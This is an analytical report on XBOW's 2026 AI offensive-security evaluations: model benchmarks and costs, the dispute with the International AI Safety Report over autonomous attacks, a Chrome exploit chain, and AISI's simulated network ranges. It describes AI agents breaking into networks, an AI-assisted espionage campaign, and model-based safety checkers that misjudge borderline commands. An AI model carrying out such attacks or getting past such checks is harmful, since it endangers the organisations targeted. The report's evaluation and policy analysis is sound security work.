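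XBOW's *Mid-Year 2026 AI Model Security Research Report* (2026) makes a weaker argument for the same view. In a passage quoted in Johnson's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026), XBOW points out that GPT-5.5 without source code beat GPT-5 with it, and attributes this to the ability to prove a vulnerability against the running system. But this compares two different models, so it shows only that GPT-5.5's other improvements helped more than source code helped GPT-5. Source code still helped GPT-5.5 a great deal.

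Mythos Preview's judgement was less impressive. XBOW asked models whether particular scripts were safe to run against a target, and compared their answers with labels its staff had assigned by hand. Mythos Preview was right in 77.8% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 81.2%. Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5 scored 90.1%, although XBOW had tuned the instructions for that model. The cases were deliberately borderline, so these scores don't reflect everyday error rates.

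According to Ziegler, Mythos Preview interpreted rules literally, while Opus 4.6 followed their intent. Mythos Preview was also better than many older models at rejecting false positives, but it sometimes rejected real findings because the evidence did not formally meet its criteria. When a company lets an AI attack its live systems, the best attacker may therefore not be the best model to supervise the attack.

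### Cheaper models

In the summer of 2026, XBOW turned to models that cost less. *The Rise of Affordable Models* covers GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own hardware. In black-box tests it performed like a leading closed model from several months earlier, and XBOW expected open-weight models to reach the level of Mythos Preview in about half a year. Muse Spark scored just below Opus 4.6. XBOW left Muse Spark out of the cost comparison because a technical problem in the preview version had made it unusually expensive to run.

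XBOW's *Grok 4.5 Poised To Take Over the Middle of the AI Security Market* followed in July, a day after xAI released Grok 4.5. The model solved about 93% of the test, slightly more than Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 within the same number of actions. With a budget of about $1 per run, it solved roughly 75%, compared with roughly 65% for its nearest rivals. It stayed ahead up to about $10, after which GPT-5.5 did slightly better. GLM-5.2 was a better choice for the smallest budgets. Grok 4.5 used about as many tokens as GPT-5.5, so its advantage came mostly from its price, which a provider can change quickly.

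Based on these results, XBOW warned that a cheap model that often fails may be more useful to an attacker than an expensive one that rarely does, because an attacker can try many targets and needs only one working exploit. Ziegler told Johnson that this had only recently become possible, because six months earlier an open model would have got lost on a long task.

The argument is sound, but the test makes attacks look cheaper than they are. At $1 per run and a 75% success rate, each success costs $1.33 on average. However, every application in the test contains a flaw that XBOW knows can be found. If only one real site in 50 had such a flaw, most of the money would go on sites with nothing to find, and the average cost per success would rise to about $67, which would still be cheap for many criminals.

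XBOW wrote about cost again in the autumn, in Ziegler and Steve Buckley's "Top AI Models for Offensive Security, Fall 2026: Why Cost Changes Everything". XBOW's *AI Evaluation* page also lists Ziegler's post "Grok 4.7 Is Different. So Is the Best Way to Use It."

Token prices can be misleading about how much a model costs to run. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) lists Grok 4.7 at the same price per token as Grok 4.6. But in an outside test on 100 private web applications and programming interfaces, reported in BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026), Grok 4.7 used two and a half times as many tokens as Grok 4.6 and cost $748 to run instead of $399. It solved 18 of the targets, while Grok 4.6 solved 21.

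### Early access and XBOW's interests

AI companies decide who may test a model before its release. OpenAI included XBOW in a small group of testers for GPT-5.5, Meta gave it early access to Muse Spark 1.1, and Ziegler described XBOW's access to Opus 4.7 as exclusive. Early access lets XBOW publish results while a new model is in the news. If XBOW wants to be invited again, it also has a reason not to criticize a model too harshly.

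XBOW also has commercial ties to OpenAI. Waisman and de Moor (2026) announced in *GPT-5.5*, published the day OpenAI released the model, that XBOW was "partnering with OpenAI". They praised the decision to make the model widely available and likened Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos to a private mailing list from around 2000, where software vendors secretly shared vulnerabilities, some of which leaked. They may be right about the policy, but XBOW was planning to offer GPT-5.5 to its customers, so it stood to gain from the release.

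Despite these ties, XBOW has published unflattering results about its partners' models, including the high cost of Mythos Preview and its poor score on command safety. XBOW also uses models from several companies, so it would gain little from favouring one of them. It is more likely to be biased towards concluding that a new model is very powerful but needs a system like XBOW's around it, as it argues in its posts on GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview.

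### How other tests compare

Outside tests broadly support XBOW's finding that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were close. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found GPT-5.5 ahead on a range of capture-the-flag tasks, while Mythos Preview did slightly better in a simulated attack on a company network.

Mythos Preview also led in *ExploitGym*, a benchmark in which the agent starts with an input that triggers a known vulnerability and must turn it into a working exploit. Mythos Preview succeeded in 157 of 898 cases and GPT-5.5 in 120. Because the number of cases is public, readers can calculate that this gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The cases come from ordinary programs, Google's V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. Ziegler also found Mythos Preview strong on this kind of low-level code, so its lead in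 *ExploitGym* is compatible with a near tie on web applications.

BB Arena's scores are much lower than XBOW's. In November 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Opus 5, solved only 22 of the 100 targets. Each target has four stages, and BB Arena counts it as solved only if the agent proves all of them. Opus 5 completed 178 of the 400 stages, or about 45%. XBOW asks for one exploit of a flaw it has found before, and its agents have specialised tools, while BB Arena runs every model in the same neutral harness. Comparing XBOW's 93% with BB Arena's 22% therefore shows little about which models are better.

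BB Arena's ranking also leaves out 11 configurations because safety refusals stopped them on more than 10 targets, so some capable models may be missing. The company has a commercial interest in the results, since it sells similar targets for AI training and benefits if current models appear to need more training.

For *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), the US consulting firm Booz Allen gave 18 models an attacker's computer each and no harness. Half of the score was for finding vulnerabilities in compiled software, and half was for how far the model got in breaking into a company network, according to the network's logs. Mythos came first with 80 points out of 100. Constantin (2026) reported in *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* that the model in 15th place matched Mythos after Booz Allen gave it an attack harness.

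This independently supports XBOW's claim that the harness matters, though it rests on one model, and Booz Allen has since updated the rankings. Dhakal and colleagues found that a better model added more than a specialised harness on the 104 public challenges. The results probably differ because Dhakal and colleagues started from Codex, which already comes with a harness, while Booz Allen's models had none. Basic tools may help much more than specialised ones. Running a general coding agent on XBOW's private test would show how much XBOW's own software adds.

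### Outside evidence on cheap models

The outside results support XBOW's warning about price. In BB Arena's test, the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 21 targets for $33, while Opus 5 solved 22 for $923. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is Now Our Best Hacking Model* (Tsarimi, 2026) reports that the same model broke into all 11 vulnerable targets in a test by the security company Enclave. The successful runs cost $4.65 in total. In five cases the model used a route that Enclave had not planned, so the test may have been easier than intended.

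Low cost also matters for people with little skill. In an earlier study by the research organisation RAND, participants struggled with hacking exercises even when they had AI assistance. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that Claude Code, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, solved each of the same exercises in under an hour, for less than $20 altogether. The instructions it received required no real knowledge of hacking.

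These tests used prepared targets, but attackers have also begun to use AI in real operations. Booz Allen cites reports that by mid-August 2026, suspected Chinese actors had used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country. That case is weak evidence about price, because state hackers can probably afford expensive models.

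## How far AI can attack without people

XBOW's HackerOne record and model tests concern single flaws in web applications. But stealing a company's data usually requires getting into the network, moving from one machine to the next, keeping access, and copying the data out. In early 2026, XBOW publicly disagreed with a large group of experts about how close AI was to doing all of this without human help.

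### What the Safety Report concluded

More than 100 experts contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026, the second edition of an annual assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They found strong evidence that criminals and state hackers were using AI. They considered AI particularly good at finding vulnerabilities and writing code, but concluded that it could not yet carry out cyberattacks autonomously.

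This conclusion combines two claims: that nobody had reported an attack that was autonomous from start to finish, and that AI could not "reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences". In laboratory studies, agents had run irrelevant commands, lost track of how far the attack had got, and failed to recover from simple errors. People therefore still set the strategy, split the work into manageable tasks and stepped in when the AI got stuck.

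The closest known case was an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. According to Briefly's *AI agents can't pull off fully autonomous cyberattacks*, Chinese hackers used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against around 30 companies and government organisations, and succeeded in a small number of cases. AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and people took part only at critical decision points. The campaign supports the experts' conclusion because it still needed people, although they had little to do. We can't tell from the percentage whether the remaining 10 to 20% was routine approvals or decisions that AI would have got wrong.

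### XBOW's reply

In a reply on XBOW's blog on March 2, 2026, Ziegler called the Safety Report excellent but thought its security conclusions applied to general-purpose AI and not to systems built for hacking. The Safety Report had noted that AI agents could complete software tasks that take a human about 30 minutes, and that the length of these tasks was doubling roughly every seven months. Ziegler considered this the wrong measure because XBOW's harness divides a pentest among thousands of short-lived agents. If one gets stuck at step 4 of 20, another starts afresh and may take a different route.

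Retrying failed steps can make an agent much more likely to finish a long task. Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time. It has only a 9% chance of completing 48 steps in a row. If the harness detects every failed step and allows one fresh attempt, the chance rises to 89%.

But Ziegler also wrote that each of XBOW's small tasks would take a person around 30 minutes, the same length as in the Safety Report. XBOW's harness therefore avoids the limit by dividing the work, which helps only if the work can be divided and checked. A web application suits this method because agents can test different pages for different flaws at the same time. In a break-in across a company network, later steps depend on the results of earlier ones, and a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

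Ziegler's first example was a 48-step exploit chain. An agent started with a minor flaw in how a server fetched files and eventually read a file on that server byte by byte. This appears to be one of the seven finds that XBOW published in July 2025. The chain is good evidence that an agent could keep track of a long task. However, Ziegler described only five kinds of step, so many of the 48 were probably small or repeated actions, and all were part of attacking one application. He also didn't say how often the system had failed at similar chains, although the experts' claim was about reliability.

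The second example concerned a remark in the Safety Report that AI lacked the precise numerical reasoning needed to break encryption. Ziegler agreed that the AI of the time could not break encryption algorithms, but argued that attackers usually find a way around them, such as finding a key left in a file. In one XBOW benchmark, the system found that an application's error messages revealed information about an encrypted cookie (data that a website stores in a visitor's browser). It wrote a working exploit and decrypted the cookie in 17.5 minutes.

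Ziegler listed this result at the start of his post, directly after writing that XBOW tests "real production systems every day", but the result came from a prepared exercise. He also quoted Dolan-Gavitt, who was "shocked" by the exploit, and introduced him as someone who had taught the subject at New York University, without mentioning that he works for XBOW. The attack is difficult but well known, and Dolan-Gavitt covered it in his course, so the system had to apply a known method rather than invent one.

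Ziegler's third piece of evidence was the 1,060 HackerOne reports, which XBOW's staff had reviewed before submission. The reports show that the system worked on many live websites, but each describes a flaw rather than a completed break-in.

Ziegler acknowledged that the Safety Report meant whole attacks, from first access to data theft, while XBOW works "in a scoped pentesting context". His examples therefore don't contradict the experts' claim about whole attacks, but they do weaken their explanation that AI cannot stay coherent over a long sequence of steps. The remaining disagreement was mostly about timing, with Ziegler expecting the gap between autonomous pentests and autonomous attacks to close faster than the experts' timelines suggested.

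### Ziegler's safety proposals

Ziegler agreed with the experts that no single safeguard is enough, and described several that XBOW uses. A safety checker examines every action before an agent takes it, and blocks any it cannot verify as safe. Network controls keep the agents within the agreed scope, and each agent can take only a limited sequence of actions against a target. Customers can add their own rules, for example if XBOW is testing a live site instead of a separate copy. Ziegler also argued that emergency stops must be automatic, because a person may not notice a problem in time.

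The network controls are probably the most dependable of these measures because they don't rely on a model's judgement. The safety checker relies on a model, and every model XBOW later reported on misjudged some borderline commands.

All these measures work only if the operator chooses to use them. They can protect XBOW's customers from its agents, but a criminal who downloads an open-weight model can leave them out. The Safety Report similarly notes that attackers can run open-weight models outside anyone's oversight.

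### The Chrome exploit of August 2026

Five months after the reply, XBOW produced its most impressive technical result, an attack on Google's Chrome browser. Chrome runs web pages inside two nested sandboxes, barriers that keep a malicious page away from the rest of the computer. XBOW combined three previously unknown bugs to cross both, so that just loading a web page could start a program on a Windows computer.

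The work ran from August 2 to August 7, 2026, and cost about $40,000 in charges for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, according to *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026). Google fixed the bugs and paid XBOW $250,000, its first reward for a full Chrome exploit under rules introduced in April 2026. XBOW published the details in October.

This is stronger evidence than XBOW's own tests, because Google confirmed the bugs and had no reason to pay for an attack that did not work. The reward was also about six times the charges for using the model, whereas XBOW's bounties in 2025 had not covered its computing costs. But people had earned as much before. SecurityWeek's *Chrome Sandbox Escape Earns Researcher $250,000* describes how a researcher known as Micky received the same amount for reporting a way out of Chrome's sandbox.

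Dolan-Gavitt was clear about how XBOW divided the work:

| AI agents | People |
|---|---|
| Searched Chrome's source code | Chose the targets |
| Tested hypotheses | Supplied context |
| Built proofs of concept | Challenged results and redirected searches |
| Developed stages of the exploit | Decided which parts to combine |

The right-hand column closely matches the role the Safety Report had described for people in AI-assisted attacks. The exploit is therefore evidence of what experts can achieve with AI agents, not of what the agents can do alone.

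The six days also followed months of preparation. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) points out that XBOW set itself the challenge at a staff meeting in January and that its first full Chrome exploit took two months. During the later project, one of the bugs turned out to be already known to Google, so XBOW replaced it with a backup.

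Dolan-Gavitt estimated that, before language models, a team of four would have needed six to nine months to develop such an exploit. XBOW's first attempt, which took two months, is a fairer comparison than its second, because the team had learned a lot by the second. Even two months would be a large saving of time if his estimate is right.

In its press release, published in Chinese by 中央社 as *XBOW因發現影響十億使用者的漏洞而獲獎* (2026), XBOW credits one researcher working with AI agents but also presents the award as the first of its kind for an autonomous hacking platform. Dolan-Gavitt calculated the cost from Codex logs, so much of the work evidently ran in a general coding agent. That fits poorly with Ziegler's emphasis on specialised harnesses. In this case, XBOW's experts supplied much of the coordination that he had attributed to software.

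The press release also wrongly gives the identifier CVE-2026-85045 to the bug in Chrome's image decoder. The Hacker News found that Google and XBOW's technical account both assign it to the bug in the JavaScript engine, and could not confirm any public identifier for the image bug. This makes the image bug harder to look up, but it doesn't cast doubt on the exploit.

Some coverage left out the people involved. Antipov (2026) wrote in the Russian headline *ИИ XBOW самостоятельно собрал цепочку взлома Chrome и Windows* that XBOW's AI had assembled the attack "on its own".

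### The AI Security Institute's simulated networks

A browser exploit gets an attacker onto one computer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI can carry out the rest of an attack without human help. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks, and lets a model attack them. One range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

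In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish this range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reported that Opus 4.6, the newest model Ziegler had mentioned in his reply, completed an average of 16 steps. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had also completed "Cooling Tower", a range focused on industrial control systems.

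| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview (newer version) | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview (newer version) | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
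| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The two early ranges were easy targets in some respects. The model started with network access, nobody was defending the networks, and setting off alarms had no consequences. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks.

Zero Energy was meant to be much harder. It had stronger security controls, and AISI did not plant a way in. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on December 1 that both models solved it in every completed run.

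*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 to complete the test, and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and $429. The fastest run took the five hours given in the headline. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind XBOW's Chrome exploit, failed every time. The tasks differ too much to compare directly, and AISI thought the model might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. Still, the contrast suggests that XBOW's researchers contributed a great deal in August.

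Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the limits of the Zero Energy result. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the public versions may refuse such a task. A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they had no login details. The network had automated security controls but no security team, cloud systems or real users. The result therefore shows that AI can get through a hardened network on its own, but not that it can do so while people are trying to stop it.

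An outside test on real software and hardware also showed clear limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* puts the model's success rate on hard challenges at 39%, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

### Whether XBOW was right about the timing

Ziegler's forecast was right. The Safety Report, as he summarised it, had suggested that AI might manage tasks of several hours by 2027. By May 2026, Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in AISI's set of separate hacking exercises on every attempt, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. AISI had estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and the next models improved faster still.

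Anthropic also underestimated how quickly other companies would catch up. It had expected another company to need six to 18 months to match Mythos Preview, but Axios reported similar results from GPT-5.5 a month after the announcement.

However, XBOW's evidence in March did not show that this would happen. Its examples stayed within single applications, and the best model AISI had tested by then got through only half of The Last Ones on average. XBOW could have tested Ziegler's claim directly by trying its system on a network of several machines, but he reported no such trial.

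Ziegler was also only partly right about the cause. The models that completed AISI's ranges were general-purpose, the kind he had said needed specialised software to show their full strength. AISI acknowledges that its separate hacking exercises underestimate what models can do because they use a simple harness, which supports his point about harnesses. But better models were enough to overturn the experts' claim about long attack sequences.

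Their other claim, that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world, is harder to judge. The suspected Chinese attacks in Asia that Booz Allen mentions come closest to contradicting it, but whether they do depends largely on what Booz Allen means by "autonomous".

### XBOW in the policy debate

The Safety Report cites XBOW as one of several sources for the claim that AI had become better at finding vulnerabilities, and lists XBOW's agent among new systems with "nascent autonomous capabilities". But Ziegler complained that the research literature had yet to catch up with practitioners, and named XBOW's benchmark and HackerOne record as evidence the experts had not included.

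They also cited XBOW as evidence that outsiders had reportedly used better harnesses to get more hacking ability out of some models than tests before release had found. This matches XBOW's August 2025 post on GPT-5. The finding is probably XBOW's most useful contribution to the policy debate, because a government or company that tests a model with only basic tools may underestimate the risk of releasing it.

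XBOW's record is less useful for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need the strictest safeguards. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its coming Astra model. One of its criteria for that level is whether a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. AISI's Zero Energy test addresses that question directly, while XBOW's pentests cover only part of such an attack.

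Defenders may not need to wait for an answer about full autonomy. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, argued in TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* that the lack of full autonomy "doesn't remove the risk", because attackers already use AI to find vulnerabilities and develop exploits with less expertise. The November 2025 campaign supports him, since the organisations that were broken into were not protected by having people make the last few decisions.
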